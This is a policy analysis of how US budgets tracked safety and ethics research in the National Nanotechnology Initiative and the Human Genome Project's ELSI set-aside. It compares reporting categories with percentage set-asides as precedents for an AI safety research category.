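# Safety research categories in the US nanotechnology and genome budgets, and their lessons for an AI safety category

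## How a US research crosscut works, and the two programs that tracked research on harm

Twice since 1990, the US government has funded research on a new technology while publicly tracking how much of the money went to studying its possible harms. In the Human Genome Project, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy paid scientists to map and read human DNA, and set aside a fixed share of their genome money for research on ethical, legal and social questions. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) has coordinated federal research on matter at the scale of billionths of a meter since fiscal year 2001. It has no fixed share for research on harm, but its member agencies report what they spend on environmental, health and safety research, and the government publishes the total each year. Both programs are precedents for a safety category in federal research on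 artificial intelligence. Their figures are easy to misread without knowing how federal research money moves, especially the nanotechnology figures, because that money is spread across many agencies.

### Why no nanotechnology budget exists

Congress funds research agency by agency, through a dozen annual appropriations bills that set how much each agency may spend. One bill funds NIH along with labor and education, another funds the Department of Energy along with water projects, and a third funds the National Science Foundation (NSF) along with commerce and justice. No bill provides a government-wide sum for nanotechnology. A chemist studying carbon nanotubes gets a grant from NSF's general research funds, and a cancer researcher building a nanoscale drug carrier gets one from NIH's.

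The NNI does not change this arrangement. *Nanotechnology*, a 2016 Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, states that the initiative has no centralized funding and that its total is the sum of the agencies' nanotechnology spending. The National Research Council's *Triennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2013) quotes a description of the NNI as "not a distinct funding program with separate budget authority or central management." The initiative cannot order an agency to start or stop funding a project.

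The National Nanotechnology Initiative grew out of informal talks among agency staff that began in the mid-1990s. They formed a working group in 1998 and in March 1999 proposed an initiative of half a billion dollars for fiscal year 2001, according to the National Academies' *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology*. President Clinton launched it in 2000. By the Congressional Research Service's count, the agencies reported $464 million for the first year and $1.9 billion for 2010. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the newest figures, $2.25 billion for 2024 and nearly $47 billion since 2001, including the request for 2026.

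The U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) gave the initiative a basis in law three years after its launch. The act authorized appropriations but did not create a budget, because agencies receive the money only if Congress also passes an appropriations bill. For fiscal year 2005 it authorized $809.8 million for five agencies, which reported about $674 million of nanotechnology spending that year. The act's authorizations did not cover NIH and the Department of Defense, which together reported another $517 million. The authorizations ended with fiscal year 2008, and Congress has continued to fund the research without them.

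The act did create a duty to report. It put the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across departments, in charge of the program. The council must divide the research into "program component areas" (PCAs), which are subject categories that cut across the agencies, and propose a coordinated budget to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It must also send Congress an annual report that breaks out spending by agency and by area, and separately shows spending on "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns." The act's list of those concerns includes the possible use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity. Congress set no minimum spending for any of this work. It last amended the act in December 2022 and left the reporting duty in place.

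### How the agencies and OMB assemble the crosscut

The resulting table, called a crosscut, adds up what many agencies with separate budgets spend on one subject. Most of what outsiders know about how it is made comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress and examined the nanotechnology figures in *Nanotechnology* (2008) and *Nanotechnology* (2012).

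The work starts inside each agency, where program managers, the officials who run particular lines of research, decide which projects count as nanotechnology and which component area each belongs to. When GAO's auditors asked in 2008 why certain projects were listed under environmental, health and safety research, program managers gave the reasons. NIH instead uses a computerized search for key words in project descriptions. GAO found that the search had missed a subproject worth $35,044 because its abstract contained none of the key words. The sum is trivial, but it shows that a total can depend on how abstracts are worded.

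The agency then adds up its projects and reports one total per area to OMB, the White House office that assembles the President's budget. OMB requests these totals every year for the budget, and is well placed to collect them because every agency already has to justify its spending to OMB. The council's nanotechnology subcommittee defines the areas. Its members come from the agencies, OMB, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the President's science office. OMB prints the definitions in Circular A-11, its standing instructions for preparing budgets. GAO reported that, as late as February 2012, those definitions were the only written guidance the agencies had.

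OMB's analysts compare the agencies' totals for consistency, and representatives of OMB and the subcommittee told GAO that agencies must not count a dollar twice. But the analysts do not see a list of projects, so they cannot tell from a total whether a program manager has filed a study under the wrong heading. Only people in that manager's agency are in a position to notice the mistake. To test the figures, GAO had to ask the agencies for the projects behind them.

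Finally, the council, which OSTP manages, publishes the totals in a yearly supplement to the President's budget, which also serves as the annual report that the act requires. Each edition gives actual spending for one year, an estimate for the next and the President's request for the year after that. The report is due at the time of the budget request, but the supplement for fiscal year 2026 is dated April 2026, eleven months after the request it accompanies and halfway through that fiscal year.

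The table below shows a finished crosscut, using National Science and Technology Council figures from that edition. It lists each agency's total for nanotechnology and the part it reported under "responsible development," the area that has replaced the older environmental, health and safety category.

| Agency (millions of dollars) | 2024 total | 2024 responsible development | 2026 proposed total | 2026 proposed responsible development |
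|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 764.9 | 19.1 | 459.0 | 8.2 |
| Department of Energy | 469.9 | 0.0 | 368.0 | 0.0 |
| NSF | 453.0 | 13.5 | 131.1 | 3.2 |
| Department of War (formerly Defense) | 374.2 | 1.1 | 394.2 | 0.0 |
| NASA | 80.1 | 0.0 | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 52.8 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 0.0 |
| Department of Agriculture | 21.6 | 1.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 12.4 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 1.3 |
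| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 4.3 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| All others | 4.8 | 0.05 | 1.9 | 0.0 |
| Total as published | 2,248.3 | 53.9 | 1,449.1 | 15.5 |

In 2024, responsible development made up 2.4 percent of the $2,248.3 million nanotechnology total. This share depends as much on the total as on the amount reported under responsible development, so it can change greatly depending on which agencies have money in a given year. Two small agencies put all their nanotechnology money under responsible development, while the Department of Energy, which had the second-largest budget in the table, put none there. An agency that reports zero may still fund work that bears on risk and report it under another heading.

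The proposed share for safety research in 2026 is 1.1 percent, less than half the 2024 share. Part of the fall comes from the loss of the occupational safety institute's $10.5 million, and part from NSF, whose whole nanotechnology budget would shrink by 71 percent. The Department of War would spend more on nanotechnology but nothing on safety research. The 1.1 percent comes from adding up separate agency budgets, so it should not be read as anyone's judgment of how much safety research nanotechnology needs.

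The White House has some influence over agencies' research priorities. OSTP and OMB send the agencies a joint memorandum on research priorities every year. According to the National Academies, the two offices told agency heads in 2004 to give high priority to research on human health and environmental issues. The National Research Council was generally unimpressed with the memoranda as a tool. The offices ask agencies to put resources into shared priorities "where appropriate," and the agencies have taken that phrase as permission to put their own missions first.

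### The Human Genome Project had a budget line

The genome project's managers avoided most of this work. In *The Human Genome Project* (1991), Robert Cook-Deegan, a physician who had followed the project's beginnings for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how scientists and officials won it a place in the federal budget. By the start of fiscal year 1988, both NIH and the Department of Energy had line items for genome research, meaning amounts budgeted specifically for it. He calls this the pivotal event in the project's adoption. The project itself ran from 1990 to 2003 and cost the United States about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, or roughly $200 million a year.

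The genome project was funded through named budgets at two agencies, so its total was known before anyone spent it. An official could give a percentage of that total to a separate office without first searching through genetics grants to decide which belonged to the project. The nanotechnology agencies have no comparable sum to divide. For a percentage rule to work in the NNI, each agency would first have to decide what counts as nanotechnology research.

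### What counts as research on harm

The two programs also tracked different things. In the nanotechnology figures, EHS research is research on the environmental, health and safety risks of nanotechnology, which are risks of physical harm. It has to cover exposure as well as toxicity, since a toxic material that never reaches anyone poses little risk. For example, the risk from titanium dioxide, which manufacturers put into sunscreens and paints as nanoscale particles, depends on how people are exposed to it. GAO cites a Food and Drug Administration publication that found the particles unlikely to penetrate the skin significantly from a sunscreen, and a report by the occupational safety institute that calls them a potential carcinogen when workers inhale them.

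ELSI research studies the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics and genomics. A typical question is whether an insurer or employer may use the result of a genetic test against the person who took it. The harm in such a case comes from how other people use the result, which may be accurate, rather than from exposure to particles. Cook-Deegan wrote that public fears about the handling of genetic information could cost the genome project its political support, so its sponsors had a political reason to fund this work. Lawyers, philosophers and social scientists do most ELSI research, while EHS research needs toxicologists and instruments for measuring particles.

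The agencies have also reported spending on the social questions nanotechnology raises, but they combined it with education spending under a separate heading from EHS research. In fiscal year 2006 that heading totaled $35.7 million, compared with $37.7 million for EHS research. Comparing the nanotechnology safety share with the genome project's reserved share therefore means comparing toxicology with law and ethics.

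Another distinction, between implications and applications research, has caused the most trouble in the nanotechnology figures. Implications research studies the harm a technology may do. GAO's example is work at the occupational safety institute on how the size of inhaled nanoparticles affects their toxicity. Applications research uses the technology for some end, which may itself be safety or a cleaner environment. NSF, for instance, funded projects that used nanotechnology to build better water filters. Because both kinds of project serve health, a program manager could in good faith file either under "environmental, health and safety". But building a better filter doesn't show whether the nanomaterial in it is toxic, so if such projects count, the safety share can rise without any new knowledge of the risks.

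For 2006, the government put the environmental, health and safety (EHS) share of its nanotechnology research budget at 3 percent, or $37.7 million out of about $1.3 billion. Auditors and outside researchers soon disputed that figure. A published share of this kind depends on how officials in several agencies labeled their projects and on how large the other spending in the table was that year. Readers can learn something about research on harm from it only once someone has decided what belongs in the category, how to count projects that belong there in part, what total the share is measured against, and how outsiders can check the labels. Before that, Congress or the agencies have to decide whether the share is an amount they must spend or only one they must report.

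## Reserving a share of the money or only reporting it

A set-aside is a share of a budget that must be spent on a named purpose. A reporting category only requires an agency to report what it spends, so an agency that spends nothing on safety research can comply by reporting zero. The Department of Energy did this in the nanotechnology figures for 2024. The genome project's managers chose a set-aside almost from the start. In nanotechnology, the chairman of a House committee tried in 2008 to add a 10 percent minimum to the reporting category.

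### A promise at a press conference

The genome set-aside began at a press conference on October 1, 1988, held by James Watson, the first director of the genome project at NIH. According to a summary published by UNC Bioethics, at the University of North Carolina, Watson responded to a reporter's question by committing, on his own authority, 3 to 5 percent of the project's budget to studying its ethical, legal and social implications. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues," he said. Reports from the planning of the project had already discussed such issues, but Watson set the percentage.

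Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022) report in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* that NIH and the Department of Energy formed a joint working group on ethics in January 1989, and that NIH invited the first grant applications that March. They write that NIH's genome center first gave ELSI grants 3 percent of its annual budget and planned to reach 5 percent within three years, which it did in 1991. Benowitz (2014), in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, quotes Jean McEwen, a later director of the program, as saying it was launched "almost as an afterthought," and puts its budget for fiscal year 1990 at $1.57 million.

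The Department of Energy had made no such promise. Al Gore, then a senator from Tennessee, learned this at a subcommittee hearing in 1989 and told a department official that setting money aside, or failing to, would be "a signal of whether you are really taken seriously." He asked for a commitment comparable to NIH's. The department settled on 3 percent and stayed there while NIH moved to 5 percent. By the end of fiscal year 1999, NIH had spent more than $58 million on its ELSI program, and the Energy Department had spent $18.2 million. At 5 percent, the department would have spent about $30 million, some $12 million more than it did.

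Until 1993 both shares were only commitments by the officials in charge, and a new director could have dropped them. Watson's successor, Francis Collins, took over that year. In June 1993 Congress passed the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act, which required the genome center to spend at least 5 percent of its money on these issues, the share NIH had already been using for two years. The requirement did not cover the Energy Department, whose 3 percent share remained a matter of policy.

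### What the law requires, and of what sum

The rule is now in section 285s of Title 42 of the U.S. Code, which was section 287c until Congress renumbered it in 2007. Subsection (a) lists six tasks for the genome institute: planning the research, reviewing and funding research proposals, developing training programs, coordinating work with other countries, informing the public, and reviewing and funding proposals on ethical and legal issues, including patents. The director must make available "not less than 5 percent" of the "amounts appropriated to carry out subsection (a)" for the last task. Social implications, the third part of the program's name, do not appear in the text.

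The minimum applies every year unless the director certifies in writing to the House and Senate committees that oversee the institute that too few ethics proposals meet the requirements of two other sections of the code, which govern the protection of human subjects and peer review. This exception keeps the institute from having to fund poor work to reach the minimum. The director cannot use it because of a tight budget or a more urgent scientific project. The exception refers to proposals on "ethical issues", while the minimum covers ethical and legal ones, so it is unclear whether a certification would lift the whole 5 percent.

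The base is harder to pin down than the percentage. In the statute it is the money appropriated for the six tasks. The institute itself uses a different description. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program*, a leaflet for researchers from the National Human Genome Research Institute, as the NIH center has been called since 1997, describes the set-aside as at least 5 percent of the institute's "extramural program budget." Extramural money pays for grants to outside researchers, as opposed to the institute's own laboratories and staff. The leaflet gives the set-aside for fiscal year 2023 as $23.53 million. If that was exactly 5 percent, the base was about $471 million:

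$23.53 million ÷ 0.05 = $470.6 million

This calculation assumes that the institute met its minimum, so an outsider would need the extramural budget from a separate source to check compliance.

The choice of base matters because the institute's whole appropriation is larger than its extramural budget. If outside grants took 70 percent of the appropriation, for example, 5 percent of the grants would be only 3.5 percent of the whole. With a grants budget of $471 million, the whole appropriation would then be about $672 million, and 5 percent of that would be $33.6 million, or $10 million more than ELSI research received in 2023. The institute's reading has some support, since "reviewing and funding research proposals" sounds like a description of outside grants. But the same list includes planning and public communication, and the word "extramural" does not appear. Drafters of a percentage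 rule would do better to name the budget account it applies to.

Because the set-aside is a percentage, it also rises and falls with the institute's budget. It grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $18 million in 2013, and by another 31 percent by 2023, before adjusting for inflation. If Congress cut a $471 million base by a tenth, the minimum would fall by about $2.4 million, even if the law stayed the same and nobody had decided to shrink ethics research.

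### The attempt to reserve 10 percent for nanotechnology safety

In April 2008 Bart Gordon, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the House Committee on Science and Technology, circulated a draft bill to amend the 2003 nanotechnology act. It would have required agencies to put at least 10 percent of the initiative's total budget into the EHS category. The President had just requested $76.4 million for that category in fiscal year 2009, which was 5 percent of the $1,527 million requested for nanotechnology as a whole. The draft would have doubled the amount to about $150 million a year.

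Witnesses debated the proposal at an April 16 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008* (2008). Gordon said that companies, academics and nongovernmental organizations had recommended the provision. Its main advocate at the hearing was Andrew Maynard, a former government scientist and chief science adviser to the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars. Maynard wanted at least $50 million a year to go to targeted research on questions that regulators and companies needed answered soon, and the rest of the 10 percent to pay for more exploratory work on how nanomaterials might cause harm.

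Floyd Kvamme, a venture capitalist, spoke against it. He co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which also served as the initiative's outside reviewer and had just called fixed percentages for EHS research "misguided." Kvamme agreed that spending on safety should go up, especially for protecting workers. But he called the number arbitrary and did not think anyone could enforce it across agencies with separate budgets.

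Industry witnesses took positions in between. Sean Murdock of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association, supported the bill as drafted and thought 10 percent was a reasonable estimate, but he wanted a research plan to determine the actual amounts. Raymond David, a toxicologist at the chemical company BASF, thought 10 percent was as good a starting point as any and suggested asking the National Academies for a figure. Robert Doering of Texas Instruments said the semiconductor industry had done no analysis that would let it name a figure.

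Kvamme's practical objection was serious because the draft set a minimum for an initiative with no money of its own. The table below shows how far each agency was from 10 percent in the 2009 request, using the figures the House Committee on Science and Technology set out before the hearing.

| Agency (millions of dollars, 2009 request) | Nanotechnology total | EHS research | EHS share | Extra needed to reach 10 percent |
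|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | 431.0 | 1.8 | 0.4% | 41.3 |
| NSF | 396.9 | 30.6 | 7.7% | 9.1 |
| Department of Energy | 311.2 | 3.0 | 1.0% | 28.1 |
| NIH | 225.7 | 7.7 | 3.4% | 14.9 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 110.4 | 12.8 | 11.6% | 0 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 14.9 | 14.3 | 96.0% | 0 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100.0% | 0 |
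| All others | 30.9 | 0.2 | 0.6% | 2.9 |
| Government as a whole | 1,527.0 | 76.4 | 5.0% | 76.3 |

A rule that applied to each agency separately would have cost $96.3 million, the sum of the agencies' shortfalls. A government-wide rule would have cost $76.3 million, because the excess at the three agencies already above 10 percent would have offset part of the shortfalls elsewhere, but it would not have settled which agencies had to pay. More than two-thirds of the combined shortfall was at the Departments of Defense and Energy, neither of which had much reason to become a center of toxicology. The agencies with the expertise and the clearest need, such as the occupational safety institute, had small budgets and no claim on other agencies' money.

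Kvamme said someone would have to give each agency its own percentage, add up the results, and then press NSF for the remainder when the total came to 9.6 percent. Maynard did not dispute this. He said the scheme could work only if an official above the agencies, probably in the White House science office, made sure the money went to the right places, and he asked for a coordinator with authority over funding allocations. The draft did create a coordinator in that office, to encourage the agencies to provide resources and to monitor whether they did. But the White House already offered roughly that encouragement in its annual priorities memorandum, and the draft gave the coordinator no power to move money between agencies.

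Gordon called the draft a work in progress. The resulting bill, H.R. 5940, was introduced on May 1, and the House Committee on Science and Technology approved an amended version on May 7, according to the committee's summary, *National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act* (2008). The House passed the bill on June 5 by 407 to 6. In *Mid-course Corrections*, Denison (2008) welcomed the vote on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund and wrote that the bill made much-needed improvements in how the initiative dealt with health and environmental concerns.

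The Senate never acted on its companion bill. *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sargent 2012), describes the later attempts. The House passed essentially the same bill again by voice vote in February 2009, but it did not get past a Senate committee. In 2010 the House science committee put a version into a larger science bill, but Congress removed it before enacting the rest, so no funding minimum for nanotechnology safety research became law.

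### What a fixed share protects

Safety research competes for money inside agencies whose main work is advancing or using a technology. Ralph Hall, the senior Republican on Gordon's committee, wrote in his statement for the hearing that agencies should keep funding EHS research as long as the need was there, but not necessarily at the expense of other nanotechnology research. With a set-aside, safety research doesn't have to win that competition every year.

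The genome case supports this argument, with a qualification. The ELSI program outlasted Watson, Collins and the genome project, and according to the institute, it was still receiving its 5 percent in 2023. But NIH had raised the share to 5 percent before any law required it, and the Energy Department voluntarily kept its share at 3 percent through the 1990s. As long as the sponsors wanted the program, they paid for it without being required to. The statute matters more for the years after the project, when the original promise no longer bound anyone and the public worry that had prompted it had faded.

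For nanotechnology, reporting seemed to work for a while. EHS spending rose from $37.7 million in 2006 to the $76.4 million requested for 2009. No minimum was in force, but congressional hearings and outside critics drew attention to the figure. But the 2026 request would cut responsible development from $53.9 million in 2024 to $15.5 million.

Holding the category at its 2024 share of 2.4 percent would have prevented only about half of that $38.4 million drop. The category would have received about $34.7 million in the 2026 request, because the nanotechnology total was shrinking too. A percentage set-aside protects against a smaller share but not a smaller total. A minimum in dollars would protect against both, though it would lose value to inflation and take a growing part of a shrinking budget.

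Supporters also argue that a fixed share lets a field form, because a philosopher or a toxicologist will not build a career around a subject if the money may end after one grant. NIH has invited ELSI proposals through the same kind of standing announcement since 1991, and its standard research grants run for three to five years. By 2014, according to Benowitz, the program had awarded nearly $317 million to more than 480 projects, and Dolan and colleagues describe it as a primary support of the whole field. This depends on having one office that controls the money. A government-wide minimum for nanotechnology would have protected the total but no particular laboratory. The occupational safety institute could still have lost its entire nanotechnology budget, as it would under the 2026 request, if other agencies reported enough spending to keep the total above the minimum.

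### The objections

Kvamme was at least largely right that 10 percent was arbitrary. Maynard had estimated the $50 million for targeted research from a list of urgent needs, but that was only 3.3 percent of the 2009 request. He had no comparable estimate for the remaining $100 million, and he told the House Committee on Science and Technology that a minimum in dollars would also work but that a percentage was simpler. David's reasoning for 10 percent was looser. He noted that companies typically spend 2 to 5 percent of their budgets on research and development, that drug companies spend 15 percent, and that 10 lies in between. Those figures cover all research, so they are little help in deciding how much of it should go to safety.

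The genome percentage had even less justification, and other countries' percentages look no more scientific. Dolan and colleagues report that the Dutch government earmarked 4 percent of a €189 million genomics program in 2001, and that Norwegian biotechnology and nanotechnology programs allocate between 2 and 5 percent. Funders appear to have picked a small round number that scientists would tolerate. Still, the arbitrary 5 percent has paid for research for three decades. Kvamme's alternative, letting a scientific strategy determine the funding, is better in principle, but nobody could have derived a budget that way in 2008 because the strategy the government had published two months before the hearing proposed no funding levels by topic or by agency.

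Another worry is that a minimum becomes a maximum. The genome record fits this well. The law allows any share of 5 percent or more, yet NIH reached 5 percent in 1991 and the institute was still describing its spending as "the 5% set-aside" in 2023. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly led the ELSI working group in 1996, thought the split between sequencing and social consequences absurd and asked, "What about 50:50?" No director took up the suggestion. Five percent may have been enough, or the share might have fallen without the law. The record does show that officials treated the figure as settled and did not reconsider it as genetic tests moved from the laboratory into medical practice.

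Nanotechnology had no such minimum, and the share for safety research fell from 5 percent in the 2009 request to about 1 percent in the 2026 request. A 5 percent minimum might well have discouraged anyone from raising the share to 8 percent, but given this decline, it would still have been worth having.

Kvamme also warned that other research would fall to nine-tenths of its previous level. That overstates the reduction, because EHS research already had 5 percent. If the total had stayed the same, the other categories would have given up $76.3 million out of $1,450.6 million, or 5.3 percent. His council said that a fixed share might reduce research on risk itself, and Kvamme's testimony suggests how. The developer of a cancer drug has to study its toxicity along with its benefits, so cutting applications research can also cut knowledge about harm. Maynard replied that such work answers questions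 about the drug but not others, such as how a worker can safely handle nanoscale titanium dioxide. His argument seems stronger for industrial materials such as paint additives, because they don't go through clinical trials.

The strongest objection for nanotechnology is that a minimum rewards relabeling. An agency below 10 percent can fund new safety studies, or it can relabel existing projects that might pass as safety research, which costs nothing. There was already much room for relabeling in 2008. The government had published two figures for the same year's risk-related research, $37.7 million and $68 million, and *Europe spends nearly twice as much as US on nanotech risk research* (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, 2008) had counted only $13 million of highly relevant work. The two official figures differed by about $30 million, and a change of definition on that scale would have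 covered two-fifths of the $76.3 million that Gordon's draft required, without any new research.

The genome institute has less scope for this because it funds most ELSI research through separate grant competitions run by a dedicated staff. It cannot turn a biologist's sequencing grant into ethics research just by relabeling it. The base used to calculate its minimum is more open to interpretation, since reading "amounts appropriated" as the extramural budget lowers the minimum without changing how any project is classified.

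## What the genome set-aside paid for and who controlled it

The genome institute has kept to its percentage. Dolan and colleagues report that between 5.1 and 5.4 percent of its budget for outside grants went to ELSI research in each year from 2018 to 2021. But spending the right amount does not ensure that the research is useful or independent. Critics accused the ELSI program of funding work that nobody used and scholars who avoided criticizing the institute that paid them.

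### What counted as ELSI spending

The best inventory of the early spending is NHGRI's *ERPEG Final Report* (2000), by an eight-member evaluation group that advisory councils at NHGRI and the Energy Department set up in 1997. The report sorts the projects that the two agencies supported through fiscal year 1999 into four areas.

| Area | Genome institute (NIH) | Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and fair use of genetic information | 40 research projects, 8 conferences | 14 research projects, 11 conferences |
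| Use of genetic tests in medicine | 70 research projects, 5 conferences | 2 studies, jointly with NIH |
| Ethics of genetic research itself | 18 research projects, 7 conferences | 9 research projects, 15 conferences |
| Education and resources | 40 education grants, 2 online resources | 46 education projects |

These are counts of projects, so they do not show how the money was divided. About three in ten projects were for education, including nearly half of those at the Energy Department. The education projects included public television programs, a genetics course that reached more than 1,200 judges, and a curriculum sent free to more than 30,000 biology teachers. Training new ELSI researchers also counts toward the set-aside, and in 2020 it took 18 percent of the institute's ELSI budget, or about $4 million.

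A strict auditor might have questioned some of this. The Department of Energy's *HGP Research Area*, a web page about its ethics program, lists a primer on the basic science of the genome project among the "products of ELSI research." Explaining how genes work is not a study of harm, though it may help someone understand a genetic test. Juengst, the philosopher who ran NIH's ELSI program in its first years, also had reservations about some of the education work. In *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996), he gave television series a low priority because they were expensive and soon forgotten, and he thought the program should not be responsible for teaching the American public genetics.

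That was a disagreement about priorities. People also argued about the ELSI program's purpose and independence. The published evaluations and critiques record no dispute over whether ELSI totals were inflated, whereas people later argued over whether the nanotechnology agencies' $37.7 million was really for research on risk.

The agencies also used other money for some costs they might have charged to the set-aside. They paid for the joint ELSI working group, which advised both programs, from their administrative budgets. When Francis Collins gave the group two professional staff members, some people wanted the money to come from the ELSI grants. According to Juengst, Collins took it from the budget for the institute's new laboratories.

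### Research without a route to policy

Under the genome project's first five-year plan, the ELSI program was supposed to identify the major issues and "develop initial policy options to address them." But most of the program's money went to research grants, which usually produce articles or books.

Hanna (1995), a science policy consultant, called the program a missed opportunity. She thought its basic flaw was that it had no authority over policy and no clear way to reach the people who did. Scholars proposed their own subjects and published in journals that few legislators read. Peer reviewers could judge the quality of proposals, but nobody was responsible for making sure someone studied the most urgent problem. She also thought the program funded too narrow a group of people. In the first round, nearly $900,000 went to eight investigators, all white men who already specialized in genetics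 and ethics.

Her most detailed example is cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that develops only in children who receive a faulty copy of the gene from both parents. Once scientists had found the gene, doctors could test healthy adults for a faulty copy. The working group discussed the new test at a workshop in September 1990, NIH asked for research proposals in April 1991, and the studies began in 1992. That August, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in its own report that carrier screening was already entering medical practice. By early 1993 the test was cheaper and more accurate, and much of the debate had died down. Hanna predicted that the studies would be useful to clinicians but would contribute little to policy.

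*Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)*, a retrospective by Boyer and McEwen (2026), who directed the program from the 1990s on, describes what happened next. The cystic fibrosis studies were the basis for a 1997 NIH conference on who should be offered the test, and medical societies used the conference's recommendations to write practice guidelines. Those guidelines were still unfinished in early 2000, nine years after NIH had asked for proposals, so Hanna was right that the process was slow. Whether she was right about policy depends on whether clinical guidelines count as policy. For a patient deciding about a test, they probably matter more than most laws.

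Congress had raised the same problem earlier. At a hearing in October 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked Bernadine Healy, the NIH director, how a legislative proposal from an ELSI study would reach Congress. Healy replied that the studies were independent and open to everyone, but that the health department would review a specific proposal and might send it to the White House. In April 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that the ELSI programs had no process for turning research into recommendations. It called for a separate advisory commission, supported by part of the ELSI grant money.

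Juengst thought these critics were looking for the wrong thing, because medical societies, regulators and legislatures all make policy about genetics, and no single channel reaches all of them. He called the program an "un-commission" that funded a community of experts, who would take their findings to whichever body could use them.

His best evidence concerns discrimination at work. In April 1991 the working group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the Americans with Disabilities Act in employment, to protect people whose genes put them at risk of a disease they did not yet have. The commission left this out of its final rules, and Hanna knew only about this refusal when she described the case. ELSI grantees kept arguing the point with the commission and Senate staff, and in March 1995 the commission issued guidance that extended the law's protection to genetic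 predispositions.

The program's influence on health insurance is harder to establish. A task force of the working group argued in 1993 that insurers should not use any information about a person's health, genetic or otherwise, to deny coverage. The Clinton administration put the task force's recommendations into a health reform bill that failed. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI research with contributing to a 1996 law that kept insurers from treating a genetic prediction as a preexisting condition, and to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. The research may well have contributed, but the evaluation group warned in 2000 that it is often hard to link one investigator's research directly to a major policy. The employment case is more convincing because the working group asked for a specific change and the agency eventually made it.

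### The end of the working group

As director, Collins also wanted practical results. He expanded the working group and gave it a larger role in developing policy. Juengst thought this was a mistake, because people would expect the group to act like a national commission when it had none of a commission's authority. Its original members were technically temporary consultants whom the institute's director could dismiss at will.

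The conflict peaked in early 1996, when Collins vetoed the group's planned collection of essays on behavioral genetics. The group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in February, accusing the institute of interfering with the group's budget and position statements. Collins denied that he had stopped the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed some limits "because it is not a free-standing commission."

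In April, Collins and the Energy Department official Ari Patrinos appointed a committee to evaluate the group. The committee criticized the arrangement in NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee*. It concluded that the group's mission was so broad that it confused the people involved, and it had heard serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence. Witnesses disagreed about whether institute staff had given the group enough information on the grants, and the committee chose not to settle the matter.

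The committee wanted the research grants to stay inside the genome project, where ELSI scholars would remain in touch with the science. It recommended moving policy work to a new advisory committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services and replacing the working group with a smaller body to oversee the grants. The working group's remaining members resigned, and its work had ended by 1997.

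Dolan and colleagues offer two readings of these events. In the first, Collins used the evaluation to get rid of a group whose agenda no longer matched NIH's. In the second, the evaluation moved policy work to bodies better placed to do it. Boyer and McEwen describe the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning, while Andrews suspected it was an investigation into her resignation. The timing makes "routine" hard to accept. But the second reading fits much of what followed, since the health secretary chartered an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. The later advisory groups inside the institute had a narrower job, mainly reviewing the grants and suggesting priorities.

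### The institute's control over its critics

Outside reviewers scored each proposal to NIH, the institute's advisory council checked the reviews and advised on priorities, and the director, not the working group, made the final decision on grants. The director was also responsible for the success of the genome research that the grantees were studying. Boyer and McEwen, who worked inside this system, acknowledge that some critics saw it as the "fox guarding the chicken coop."

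Some of the suspicion went back to James Watson. After leaving the program in protest, Andrews reported hearing him say at a meeting, "I wanted a group that would talk and talk and never get anything done." But people who had worked closely with Watson told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the program, and one member said Watson had insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a biologist who was skeptical of the genome project. Watson's motives remain unclear, but the director's control over the grants continued after he left NIH in 1992.

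The choice of subjects is better evidence. Participants at a 1991 workshop ranked the questions that ELSI research should address, but they did not rank the question of whether the genome project should go ahead at all. Two early grantees, George Annas and Sherman Elias, found this unremarkable because they thought the project was not the right funder for an objective assessment of its own priority. Juengst accepted the same limit. Research on whether a program deserves its money therefore needs another sponsor.

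The neglect of patents is harder to excuse, because Congress had named them in the 1993 law. Hanna found that the working group had left commercial questions off its early list of priorities, and that only one grant, for $100,000 in 1992, dealt directly with the genome project's effects on science as an enterprise. A member told her the group had assumed that other staff at the institute were handling commercial questions. The Energy Department did fund respected legal work on patents, but in 2000 the evaluation group still found that the effect of commercial interests on genome research had been "largely overlooked." Boyer and McEwen write that the program had no major influence on patent policy until after 2004, when the institute began to fund large ELSI research centers. NIH could thus meet the percentage for years while giving little attention to a topic that Congress had singled out,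 though none of this shows that the institute suppressed the subject.

Juengst argues that peer review protects the program's independence, because scholars choose their own questions, outside experts judge the proposals, and the government has little say over what grantees conclude. He knew of one case of political interference, in which NIH canceled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, then reinstated it because of the controversy that followed. He also named grantees who studied the genome project itself, including Dorothy Nelkin, who analyzed the metaphors that genome scientists used to promote their work. One geneticist told him that he had seen no other federal science program fund its own critics.

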